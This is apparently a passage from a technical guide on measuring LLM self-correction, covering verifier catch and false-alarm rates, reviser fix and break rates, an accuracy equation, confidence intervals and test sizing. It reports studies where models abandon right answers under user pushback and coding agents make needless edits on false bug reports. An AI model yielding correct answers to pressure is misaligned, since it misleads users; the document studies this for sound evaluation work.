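An agent, a model that takes a series of actions such as clicking through a website, doesn't have a single first answer to freeze. It can make several errors in one task, notice some of them and recover from others without comment. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, annotated 1,259 traces of agents using websites and desktop programs and found 1,403 errors. Their unit is the error event, so a trace can have several rows. Each row records:

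- the step at which the error began
- the step at which the agent recognised it, if this is visible
- the step at which the agent recovered, if it did
- the criterion for recovery, meaning the observable state that shows the problem is gone
- the evidence in the trace for each of these

In one trace, an agent searching for flights selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" into it at step 4. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8 to resume the search. A log covering only the end of the task would omit the error, its detection and the recovery.

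The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors, but in 172 of those cases they showed no visible sign of having recognised the error. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for no reason and then choose the right product. These cases correspond to wrong first answers that become right final answers without a flag, so recognition and recovery need separate fields. Otherwise, recoveries that came from carrying on with the task would count as successes of the agent's checking.

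The results also depend on how the log counts errors. Duan and colleagues count repeated failed repairs as part of the same event, but start a new event if the error returns after a confirmed recovery. An error still present when the trace ends counts as not recovered. The agent might have fixed it with more steps, so the log should include the step limit.

This kind of error log supplies the denominators for the catch and fix rates but not for the false-alarm rate. For that, annotators also need to mark the steps that were right and note when the agent "corrected" one of them. For systems with several model calls, Reitich advises recording success before and after each call, which gives each call its own before-and-after table. This is practical when a test can check the intermediate result, such as a program that should compile. For a half-finished web search, someone first has to decide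 what counts as a correct intermediate state.

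## When false alarms cancel the corrections

Writing the change in accuracy in terms of the four rates shows which part of the loop caused a gain or loss, and what change the same rates would produce in a more accurate model.

### The accuracy equation

Wrong first answers make up a share 1 − *p* of all items, and the step corrects a share *h* × *f* of them. Right first answers make up a share *p*, and the step spoils a share *a* × *b* of them. If unflagged answers stand, nothing else changes:

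change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)·*h*·*f* − *p*·*a*·*b*.

In the running example, this is 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 − 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.070 − 0.048 = 0.022, or 22 answers in 1,000.

The equation is bookkeeping, so it is exact when all the rates come from the same run. It also did well in Polat and colleagues' test on chemical formulas, where some of the rates came from separate runs. The models got 22% of formulas wrong, the verifier caught 82% of the errors, and the reviser fixed 97% of those. These figures predict a final error rate of 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 4.5%, and the observed rate was 4%. (The calculation ignores any right formulas that the loop broke.)

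But the equation doesn't distinguish between correcting an answer and making it readable. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) uses the same equation and splits the accuracy change into a part where both answers were readable and a part where only one was. In the 12 combinations of model and task with a substantial share of unreadable answers, the second part, which reflects formatting, was generally larger.

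To find the break-even point, set the change to zero and rearrange:

*h*·*f* / (*a*·*b*) = *p* / (1 − *p*).

The step helps when the left side, the correction rate divided by the corruption rate, is larger than the right side, the odds that a first answer is right. In the example, the left side is 0.35/0.06, or about 5.8. The odds are 4 at an initial accuracy of 80% and 9 at 90%, so the step helps at 80% and hurts at 90%. The two sides are equal when *p* = *c* / (*c* + *g*) = 0.35/0.41, which gives a break-even accuracy of 85.4%.

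| Initial accuracy | Fixed per 1,000 | Broken per 1,000 | Net change | Flag precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 175 | 30 | +145 | 82% |
| 80% | 70 | 48 | +22 | 54% |
| 85.4% | 51 | 51 | 0 | 44% |
| 90% | 35 | 54 | −19 | 34% |
| 95% | 17.5 | 57 | −39.5 | 20% |

Every row uses the same catch, false-alarm and fix rates. As initial accuracy rises, there are fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. In practice, these rates would probably change with the model too.

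According to Reitich, self-correction raises accuracy only if the correction rate is more than 3 times the corruption rate when initial accuracy is 75%, and more than 19 times when it is 95%. Since a correction rate can't exceed 100%, a step with a corruption rate above about 5.3%, such as the example's 6%, lowers accuracy in the 95% case even if it repairs every error.

The last column of the table leads to a simpler test. Revision fixes a wrong flagged answer with probability *f* and breaks a correct one with probability *b*, so the step raises accuracy only if flag precision exceeds *b* / (*b* + *f*), which is 0.40/0.90 = 44% in the example. All three quantities come from flagged items, so a team that can't grade every answer can still learn whether the step helps by grading the flagged answers before and after revision. This won't give the catch rate, which also requires counting the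 errors that weren't flagged.

### What a point on each rate is worth

The equation also gives the value of improving each rate by one percentage point while the others stay the same.

| Improvement | Formula | Answers gained per 1,000 at 80% | At 90% |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Catch rate up one point | (1 − *p*)·*f* | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| False-alarm rate down one point | *p*·*b* | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Fix rate up one point | (1 − *p*)·*h* | 1.4 | 0.7 |
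| Break rate down one point | *p*·*a* | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Lowering the false-alarm rate by one point helps as much as raising the catch rate by *p*·*b* / ((1 − *p*)·*f*) points, which is 3.2 points when *p* is 80% and 7.2 when it is 90%. If a new verifier prompt raises the catch rate by 10 points and the false-alarm rate by 4, then at 80% it gains 10 correct answers and loses about 13.

At 90%, even with a perfect catch rate, the step in the example would fix 50 answers and break 54. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 15% to just under 9.7%, with the catch rate unchanged, would be enough for the step to fix more answers than it breaks.

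False alarms don't always matter more than missed errors. A point of false alarms outweighs a point of catch rate exactly when *p*·*b* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*f*, which means when initial accuracy is above

*f* / (*f* + *b*).

In the example, the threshold is 0.50/0.90, or 56%. If the model is right on only half the problems, raising the catch rate by one point gains 2.5 correct answers and lowering the false-alarm rate by one point gains 2.0, so missed errors are the bigger problem. The threshold is higher when the reviser rarely abandons right answers. With a break rate of 5% instead of 40%, false alarms would matter more than missed errors only if the model were initially right on more than 91% of problems. If the break rate is zero, false alarms can't lower accuracy and only use extra computation and time.

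A developer can use the same threshold to decide whether to revise every answer. Revising every answer makes both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate 100%, so the break-even accuracy is also *f* / (*f* + *b*).

Polat and colleagues supplied the reference value with each flag, so the fix rate was between 80% and 97% for every type of claim they tested. The catch rate ranged from 19% to 94% and accounted for most of the differences in benefit. But when they tested self-critique without tools on formation energies (the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms), it fixed 35 answers and broke 55.

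A comparison of two reviewers shows that a high catch rate can be of little use. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. Different reviewers then checked the same solutions, and Flash-Lite revised whatever each reviewer rejected. The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

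| | Self-review | Review by gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---:|---:|
| Catch rate | 41/48 = 85% | 27/48 = 56% |
| False-alarm rate | 18/52 = 35% | 1/52 = 2% |
| Fix rate | 9/41 = 22% | 12/27 = 44% |
| Break rate | 3/18 = 17% | 0/1 |
| Change in right answers | +6 | +12 |

Self-review caught 14 more errors than the other reviewer but repaired three fewer. It also changed three right answers to wrong ones, while the other reviewer changed none. With only 100 problems, the difference in final accuracy between the two reviewers is not statistically significant, though the difference in false alarms is. A third reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, rejected only two solutions and changed no final answers, but it doubled token use.

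### What a reviser does when the verifier is wrong

A low break rate limits the damage from false alarms, because the reviser can recheck the work and keep its right answer. In Tanveer's self-review condition, Flash-Lite did this after 15 of the 18 false alarms. If it had changed all 18 answers, the total would have fallen from 52 to 52 + 9 − 18 = 43. A developer who replaced Flash-Lite with a more compliant reviser could therefore turn a gain into a loss, even with the same verifier.

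Tanveer interprets the 15 unchanged answers as cases where the model ignored the critique. In some of them, the model may instead have reworked the problem in response to the critique and got the same result. Tanveer also stresses that all three changed answers became wrong, but any change to a right answer had to produce a wrong one because each problem had only one correct number.

Most evidence on break rates comes from studies of pushback, in which a user disputes an answer without offering new evidence. The dispute flags the answer but gives no useful critique. Researchers can estimate both *b* and *f* by disputing right and wrong answers alike. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models, but this overall flip rate doesn't separate repairs from damage. In SycEval, a 2025 benchmark of mathematics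 and medical questions summarised in *PARROT* (2025), models gave way in about 58% of cases, and most of those changes were from wrong to right.

Under pushback, small models seem to abandon right answers much more often than they correct wrong ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two models switched from right answers to wrong ones in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, and corrected 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers. At those rates, disputing every answer would lower a model's accuracy if it started above about 23% to 25%.

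In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) extended the test to eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They asked trivia questions and pushed back in four ways, such as expressing doubt or citing an expert. They worded each type of pushback five ways.

| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Break-even accuracy if every answer is disputed |
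|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.9% | 3.6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.3% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.1% | 22.9% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.6% | 9.7% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 33.3% | 51% |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that asking a model to double-check is roughly neutral at 7 to 8 billion parameters, where the two rates are about equal, but this holds only for a model that is right about half the time. Qwen2.5-7B passed an initial screening on 381 of the 568 questions, or 67%. At that accuracy, disputing every answer would lower accuracy by about six percentage points. The repair rates are also uncertain. They come from only 120 to 224 exchanges per model, and the description of the screening suggests that many of the "wrong" answers had passed an automatic string match before a language-model judge marked them wrong, so they may not be typical errors.

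The result of challenging a model's answer can depend on how much the model may write before it answers again. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four open models multiple-choice questions from two standard test sets, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write freely up to a token limit before giving its final choice. Lee read each choice from the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D, which avoids errors in extracting an answer from text. In the table below, the rows for each model and test set use the same questions.

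| Model and questions | Initial accuracy | Token limit | Break rate | Fix rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 66% | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| | | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 70% | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| | | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 86% | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| | | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
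| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 77% | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

All three gains with long replies are statistically significant, but among the losses only Qwen3-8B's is. Longer replies helped mainly by raising the fix rate. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, they raised the break-even accuracy from 59% to 76%, above the model's initial accuracy of 66%. A verifier's false alarms would therefore have mattered more than its misses with short replies, but less with long ones. OLMo-2-7B repaired wrong answers on ARC at nearly three times the rate it broke right ones, but its break-even accuracy was 74%, just below its initial accuracy of 77%. Its estimated loss is consistent with the equation, though too small to distinguish from zero.

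The models were small and were tested with a single generic challenge, so the numbers may not apply to a large model that receives a detailed critique. But given the effect of the token limit, a developer who cuts the reviser's output to save money may lose more repairs than the saving is worth. Scores in the log should also be based on the final answer, not the tone of the reply, because OLMo-2-7B opened at least 80% of its replies with a concession, even when it kept a right answer.

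A low break rate isn't useful if the reviser has just stopped changing answers. Lee tried steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. When Qwen3-4B answered without room to reason, the strongest setting cut the break rate from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the fix rate from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy didn't change. Instructing the model not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect on either rate.

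Larger models also differ in how they respond. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models and included a control that asked for a second answer without any pushback, to separate the effect of being told "you are wrong" from that of answering twice. In arithmetic tests with six of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation under pressure. In the conditions where it recalculated most, 85% to 94% of its replies with visible work ended on the right answer, depending on the wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones when a user asserted the opposite, and 98% of its replies without visible work changed the answer.

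Huang and Zhang also found that Sonnet 4.6 was less likely to abandon a right answer when the conversation contained its full derivation. Pushback made the model abandon right answers more often, by 4 to 6 percentage points with the derivation and by 17 to 32 with only the value and verdict. On a fresh set of problems, it was unclear whether the derivation had this effect. When a derivation contained one wrong step, the model was also less likely to correct the resulting wrong answer, although it still corrected many of these. A developer who passes the derivation to the reviser may therefore lower both the break rate and the fix rate.

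The wording of the flag matters too. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) tested 20 right answers per model and found that "Are you sure?" led GPT-5.2 to abandon four of them (20%). With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. A critique of the reasoning that didn't assert an error led neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-4 Turbo to abandon any right answers.

Giving the reviser the original evidence can also keep it from changing right answers. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), models that revised speech transcripts from the text alone altered 12.8% to 31.9% of the error-free drafts. With the audio, they altered 1.0% to 2.6%. Some changes affected only spelling conventions, and two of the three test sets had few error-free drafts. The models with audio also repaired slightly fewer errors when correcting their own transcripts, but the damage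 fell by more.

Coding agents face a similar test when they receive a bug report about code that someone has already fixed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 such tasks, and they made undesirable changes in 35% to 65% of cases. This range shows how often the agents acted on a false alarm, but not how often they broke the code, because an unnecessary edit doesn't always break a program. The agents did better when the instructions explicitly said that doing nothing could count as success.

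*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad in which a separate step reviews the verifier's bug report before the solver revises its proof. The solver can then disagree with an item and clarify the proof instead of changing the argument. The review lowers the false-alarm rate, and letting the solver disagree lowers the break rate.

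### Should a regression count for more than a repair?

The accuracy equation gives one repair the same weight as one regression. This is reasonable if users see only the final answer, because a wrong answer does the same harm whether or not a right draft came before it. The case for giving regressions more weight is stronger when people already rely on the first answer, as with working code in a shared repository, because a regression may then break other things and take time to trace. Repairs can also matter more than regressions, for instance when the step fixes dangerous errors and introduces trivial ones.

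To allow for this, let λ be the cost of a regression and *k* the cost of a revision, both measured in repairs. The average value of the step per item is then

(1 − *p*)·*h*·*f* − λ·*p*·*a*·*b* − *k*·((1 − *p*)·*h* + *p*·*a*).

The last bracket is the share of answers that the verifier flags. Zhang proposes a similar formula with separate weights for harm and computation, but tests it only with harm weighted the same as recovery and computation given a weight of zero. The verifier also uses computation on every answer, flagged or not, so a complete formula must subtract that too.

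With λ = 3 and free revisions, the example at 80% is worth 70 − 3 × 48 = −74 repairs per 1,000 problems. The step still raises accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, but a team that uses this weight should switch it off. The break-even accuracy becomes *c* / (*c* + λ·*g*) = 0.35/0.53, or 66%. To break even at 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 15% to 7.3%. At that accuracy, lowering the false-alarm rate by one percentage point would add as much value as raising the catch rate by 9.6 points.

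Revisions have a smaller effect in this example. If each revision offsets a fiftieth of a repair, the 260 revisions offset 5.2 repairs. This reduces the value at equal weights from 22 to 16.8 and increases the loss at λ = 3 from 74 to 79.2. At equal weights, the step has a net benefit only if a repair is worth more than about 12 revisions, not counting the resources used for verification. In Tanveer's experiment, each additional right answer took about 25,600 tokens with self-review and 23,700 with gpt-oss-20b, including both reviewing and revising.

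Few teams can say exactly how many repairs make up for one regression. It is easier to calculate the break-even number, above which revision is no longer worthwhile. If we ignore the resources that revision uses, this is the number of repairs divided by the number of regressions. In the example, it is 70/48, or about 1.5, at 80% initial accuracy and 35/54, or about 0.65, at 90%. In Zhang's data, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 381 answers and broke 44 on the grade-school mathematics problems, so its break-even number is 8.7. Olmo-3.1-32B repaired 96 and broke 40 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, which gives 2.4. Both runs raised accuracy, but if one regression counts as much as three repairs, only the first would be worth keeping.

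## How many items are needed and how far the rates carry over

The precision of each estimated rate depends on the size of its own denominator, so a test of 1,000 items can measure one rate well and another badly.

### Each rate has its own denominator

The table shows how precisely the running example of 1,000 problems measures each rate. The 95% interval is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count.

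| Rate | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Catch rate | 140/200 | 70% | 63% to 76% |
| False-alarm rate | 120/800 | 15% | 13% to 18% |
| Fix rate | 70/140 | 50% | 42% to 58% |
| Break rate | 48/120 | 40% | 32% to 49% |
| Correction rate | 70/200 | 35% | 29% to 42% |
| Corruption rate | 48/800 | 6.0% | 4.6% to 7.9% |

A more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers on which to measure the catch rate. With 200 items and 95% accuracy, only 10 answers are wrong. If the verifier catches 7 of them, the interval for the catch rate runs from about 40% to 89%. The fix rate is measured only on those 7 caught errors, so if the reviser repairs 4, the interval runs from 25% to 84%. The false-alarm rate is measured on the 190 right answers, and 19 false alarms would give an interval of 6.5% to 15%.

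These are Wilson intervals. For *k* events in *n* items, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two limits are

(*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z*·√(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²).

For 7 catches in 10, this is (8.92 ± 3.43)/13.84, or 0.40 and 0.89.

The more familiar formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96·√(rate × (1 − rate)/*n*), relies on the central limit theorem, which holds only for large samples. If the verifier caught all 10 errors, this formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's would give 72% to 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. In small samples, intervals from resampling the data also contained it less than 95% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson intervals or a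 simple Bayesian alternative.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the usual formula for error bars, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands of questions. But the catch rate is measured only on wrong answers, so even a large benchmark can give a small sample. Measuring a catch rate near 70% to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 wrong answers, which requires about 400 items if the model is 80% accurate and 1,600 if it is 95% accurate. Measuring it to within 5 points takes about four times as many.

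If an event never occurs in *n* items, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This "rule of three" approximates the solution of (1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05, the rate at which *n* items would have a 5% chance of showing no events. With no regressions among 600 right answers, the corruption rate is below about 0.5%, which is also the limit that Liu and Meng propose. A single regression would raise the upper Wilson limit to about 0.9%. For very small samples, the equation is more accurate than the shortcut. For example, Tanveer's break rate of 0/1 is compatible with any true rate up to 95%.

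### Testing fixes against regressions

McNemar's test compares the number of fixes with the number of regressions. It ignores items whose correctness didn't change, since they don't affect the net result. With 70 fixes and 48 regressions, the test statistic is

χ² = (70 − 48)² / (70 + 48) = 484/118 = 4.1,

which gives a *p*-value of about 0.04. If fixes and regressions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

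Software may offer several versions of this test, and here their *p*-values fall on both sides of the usual 5% threshold. The version above and the "mid-*p*" version give 0.043, while the exact version and the one with a "continuity correction" give 0.053. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. The mid-*p* version's false-positive rate never exceeded the nominal 5%, and the version above sometimes exceeded it by up to 0.4 percentage points. The exact and corrected versions had rates so far below 5% that Fagerland and colleagues advise against reporting either. An engineer should choose the version before seeing the result.

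The accuracy gain of 2.2 percentage points has a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of √(118 − 22²/1,000)/1,000, or 1.08 points, which gives an interval of 0.1 to 4.3. Treating the accuracies before and after as two independent samples would give a wider interval, −1.2 to 5.6. Miller recommends the first, paired calculation because it removes the variation that comes from some questions being easier than others and needs no extra data.

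For quantities without a simple formula, such as the break-even accuracy, an engineer can use a paired bootstrap. This means repeatedly drawing random rows from the paired log and recalculating everything:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    sample = draw N rows from the log, with replacement
    compute every rate and the net change from sample
sort the 10,000 values of each quantity
report the 250th and the 9,750th as the 95% interval
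```

Each draw must take the whole row, so that the first answer, verdict and final answer stay together. In the running example, the break-even accuracy is 85.4%, with an interval of roughly 81% to 89%. The model's initial accuracy of 80% is just below that interval, which fits with the barely significant gain.

Reitich had a model revise 357 working programs in two ways. The corruption rates differed by 20.2 percentage points, with a paired bootstrap interval of 15.4 to 24.9 points. Even a large test can give a wide interval if the model starts with few right answers, as in Zhang's results on 1,319 grade-school problems. Llama-3.1-8B started with only 230 right answers, and its corruption rate of 19.1% has an interval of 14.2% to 24.3%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B started with 1,049, and its rate of 4.2% has an interval of 3.0% to 5.5%.

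The bootstrap can't produce events that are missing from the log, so if the log has no regressions, the interval for the corruption rate is 0% to 0%. The rule of three gives a more realistic upper limit.

### Items that are not independent

All these formulas assume that the items are independent. They aren't when several items ask about the same passage, or when the log contains several samples of the same question. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. A test with one ninth as many independent questions would have the same standard error.

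To correct for clusters, give each item a score of +1 for a fix, −1 for a regression and 0 otherwise, then subtract the average score. The clustered standard error of the net change is

(1/*n*)·√(sum over clusters of (total of the scores in the cluster)²).

When all clusters have *m* items, clustering multiplies the ordinary standard error by about √(1 + (*m* − 1)·ρ), where ρ is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. Suppose the 1,000 rows in the running example came from 250 questions with four samples each, and ρ is 0.3. The standard error rises from 1.08 to 1.49 points, and the interval for the gain becomes −0.7 to 5.1, so the gain is no longer significant.

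The bootstrap likewise needs to draw whole questions with all their rows. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for paraphrases of the same question. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

Clusters can also come from a shared context. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had verifiers check 465 solutions, each after one of 50 stored conversations. About nine solutions shared each conversation, so the test had closer to 50 independent items than 465 for measuring the conversations' effects. Resampling conversations instead of solutions widened the intervals for their main comparison by a median of 14%.

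Extra samples per question reduce the noise from the model's own randomness. In an example by Miller where question difficulty is evenly spread, a second sample cuts the variance of measured accuracy by a third, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds. Adding questions has no such limit and is also the better way to find new kinds of wrong answers, because repeated samples of a question often fail in the same way.

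### Planning the size of a test

The size of a test should follow from the smallest net change that would affect a decision. Let δ be that change and *s* the share of items whose correctness changes in either direction. For right-or-wrong scores with one sample per question, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

*n* = 7.85 × (*s* − δ²) / δ².

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true change of δ at the 5% significance level.

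| Smallest change that matters | *s* = 6% | *s* = 12% | *s* = 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 point | 4,700 | 9,400 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 1,170 | 2,350 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 520 | 1,040 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 180 | 370 | 620 |

Halving the smallest change that the test must detect roughly quadruples the number of items needed. A step that changes many answers, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, also needs a larger test than one that makes a few good changes.

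In the running example, *s* is 11.8% and the true gain might be 2.2 points. Detecting a gain of that size with 80% probability takes about 1,900 items. With 1,000 items, the chance of detecting it was only about 53%, so another team with the same system and a fresh set of problems could easily have found no significant gain. With 200 items, the smallest gain the test would detect with 80% probability is nearly 7 points.

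The share *s* usually has to come from a pilot run, and a cautious plan would use a value near the top of its interval. Checking that the target gain is possible also helps. At 95% accuracy, a correction rate of 35% can add at most 1.75 points, even with no regressions. With a corruption rate of 1%, the gain would be 0.8 points and *s* would be 2.7%, so detecting the gain would take about 3,300 items.

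When a team tests several prompts or verifiers, the best result can look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, adjusts *p*-values for the number of comparisons. It can also estimate the sample size needed by simulation when the formula's assumptions don't hold.

### Adding wrong answers to the test set

When wrong answers are rare, an engineer can collect more of them by generating and scoring first answers for a large pool of items. The engineer then runs the verifier and reviser on all the wrong answers but only a random sample of the right ones. This doesn't bias the four rates, because each is a share of only the wrong answers or only the right answers.

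Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and gets 500 wrong. The engineer keeps those 500 and picks 500 of the 9,500 right answers at random. With the rates from the running example, the verifier catches 350 errors and the reviser repairs 175 of them. The verifier also raises 75 false alarms, which lead to 30 regressions. The interval for the catch rate is 66% to 74%, compared with 56% to 81% for an ordinary sample of 1,000 questions with 50 wrong answers.

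Final accuracy and flag precision do depend on the mix of right and wrong answers, so the engineer has to reweight them. Each right answer in the set represents 19 in the pool (9,500/500), so it gets a weight of 19, and each wrong answer gets a weight of 1.

| | As counted in the enriched set | After reweighting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flag precision | 82% | 20% |
| Change in accuracy | +14.5 points | −4.0 points |

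Without reweighting, a harmful step would look very useful. The reweighted change agrees with the accuracy equation.

Enrichment makes the catch and fix rates more precise, but can make the net change less precise. Nearly all the uncertainty in the net change comes from the corruption rate, which is estimated from only 500 right answers in the enriched set. The margin of error for the net change is about 2.0 points with the enriched set, compared with 1.7 for an ordinary sample of the same size. A team that needs the net change as well as the catch and fix rates should keep more of the right answers.

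The extra wrong answers must come from the same model and the same pool of questions. Harder questions or planted errors would introduce a different kind of error, and reweighting by correctness can't remove that difference. The engineer must also keep the first answers unchanged, as in any paired log.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri used 929 right and 929 wrong solutions from four mathematics benchmarks, and each benchmark contributed as many right solutions as wrong ones. This keeps differences between benchmarks from distorting a comparison of the two groups. In real use, errors are concentrated in the harder tasks. An engineer estimating a real system's catch rate from such a set would have to weight each benchmark by its share of that system's errors.

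### Rates belong to a task mix and a procedure

A narrow interval shows only that the measurement is precise for one set of tasks. Correction and corruption rates are averages over a mix of easy and hard problems, so they can change if that mix changes, even if the model behaves the same way on each type of problem.

Reitich tested how much this matters with generated arithmetic problems at five depths of nesting. Mistral solved each problem alone and then again after reading a worked solution by Llama 3.2. There was no verifier, so the experiment measured only *c* and *g*. Reitich estimated these rates on two sets of problems, then combined them with the initial accuracy on a third set to predict that set's final accuracy. One prediction used a single pair of rates for all depths, and the other used a separate pair for each depth. Reitich then reweighted the same outcomes to imitate populations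 whose problems all had the same depth.

| Mix of problems | Average error, single pair of rates | Average error, separate rates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original equal mix | 0.0078 | 0.0084 |
| One depth only, average | 0.0711 | 0.0375 |
| One depth only, worst case | 0.1408 | 0.0990 |

On the original mix, both predictions were off by less than one percentage point. When the mix changed, predictions from the single pair were off by 7.1 points on average and those from the separate rates by 3.75. The single pair did well on the original mix partly because its errors at different depths cancelled out. A successful prediction on new problems from the same source is therefore weak evidence that the rates will hold elsewhere.

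Even the separate rates for each depth left sizeable errors, probably in part because splitting the data leaves few items per rate. Each correction rate used only the problems of one depth that Mistral got wrong on its first attempt.

Real tasks rarely have labels as useful as depth. Reitich had Qwen 2.5 choose between two answers by Llama 3.2 on GSM8K, the same 1,319 grade-school problems that Zhang used. Shifting the mix between short and long questions changed the predicted accuracy by about 0.5 points, well below the 2 to 3 points of random noise in each group.

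Of six features that Reitich tried, the number of sentences separated the problems best. The step seemed to help on questions with up to five sentences and hurt on the 134 longer ones. But the published rates for the longer questions imply only two fixes and five regressions, which could easily be chance. Reitich also chose the feature after seeing the results for all six, and calls the finding exploratory. The analysis found no clear differences with these features and sample sizes, but that doesn't show that one pair of rates is safe to use across GSM8K.

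The rates also depend on the exact procedure. In another test, Qwen 2.5 chose among four answers to each of 200 problems, with the original answer listed first. Reitich then shuffled the same answers and had the model choose again.

| | Original answer first | Shuffled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chose the answer listed first | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Chose the original answer | 79.0% | 28.0% |
| Correction rate | 25.5% | 34.9% |
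| Corruption rate | 1.7% | 8.4% |
| Final accuracy | 79.5% | 77.0% |

Much of the low corruption rate came from a preference for whichever answer was listed first. Shuffling the answers lowered the number correct by a net five, which is within the noise. It gained five right answers on the 28 problems where the original answer was wrong and an alternative was right, but lost ten on the 81 where the answers differed and no alternative improved on the original.

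Earlier text in the conversation can also shift the rates. Mazaheri and Mazaheri showed three models a completed check and repair of a different problem before asking them to verify a new solution. This lowered the false-alarm rate in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated conversation of similar length. The models seemed to become less likely to flag any solution, right or wrong, and did not get detectably better at telling the two apart. A verifier that checks many answers in one long conversation may therefore have different rates from one that starts a new conversation for each answer.

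Swapping the models' roles can matter even more. When Llama 3.2 read Mistral's solutions to 500 arithmetic problems, it corrected 32 of the 81 wrong answers and made 114 of the 419 right answers wrong. When Mistral read Llama's solutions to the same problems, it corrected 263 of the 327 wrong answers and made 10 of the 173 right answers wrong. A single "correction ability" for either model wouldn't describe these results.

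### What a report must contain

For a reader to recompute every rate and judge where it applies, a report needs:

- **The joined counts.** Give the number of items in each of the eight combinations of first answer, verdict and final answer. If some verdicts were unreadable, "none" is a third verdict and there are twelve combinations.
- **The items.** Name the source, the number of distinct questions, the number of samples per question and any other clusters. Give the same counts for each task group whose share may change in use.
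- **The sampling.** If the test set is enriched, give the number of right and wrong answers in the original pool and the weight of each item.
- **The success rule.** Include the version of the answer key or tests, how the code extracts answers, and the results of any manual check of the labels.
- **The procedure.** List the models, full prompts, temperatures and token limits, the order of any candidate answers, and what the verifier and reviser could see, including earlier conversation.
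- **The failures.** Count unreadable, empty and cut-off outputs at each stage, say how the system handled them, and keep them in the denominators.
- **The comparison runs.** Give the joined counts for revising every answer and for any random-flag or fresh-attempt runs on the same first answers.
- **The uncertainty.** Give an interval for each rate and for the net change, with the method and the unit of resampling.
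- **The choices made along the way.** State how many prompts, thresholds or groupings the team tried, and whether it chose among them on the same items that produced the final figures.
- **The rows themselves, if possible.** Anonymous item identifiers with the three outcomes are enough to repeat the tests and to compare another system on the same items.

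## Studies that count how answers change

Most studies score each answer before and after self-correction but don't record the verifier's verdict separately. Readers can use these scores to calculate the correction rate *c*, the corruption rate *g* and the break-even accuracy, *c* / (*c* + *g*). Some early studies published only the overall accuracy before and after, which is not enough to calculate *c* or *g*.

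### The drop from 191 to 183

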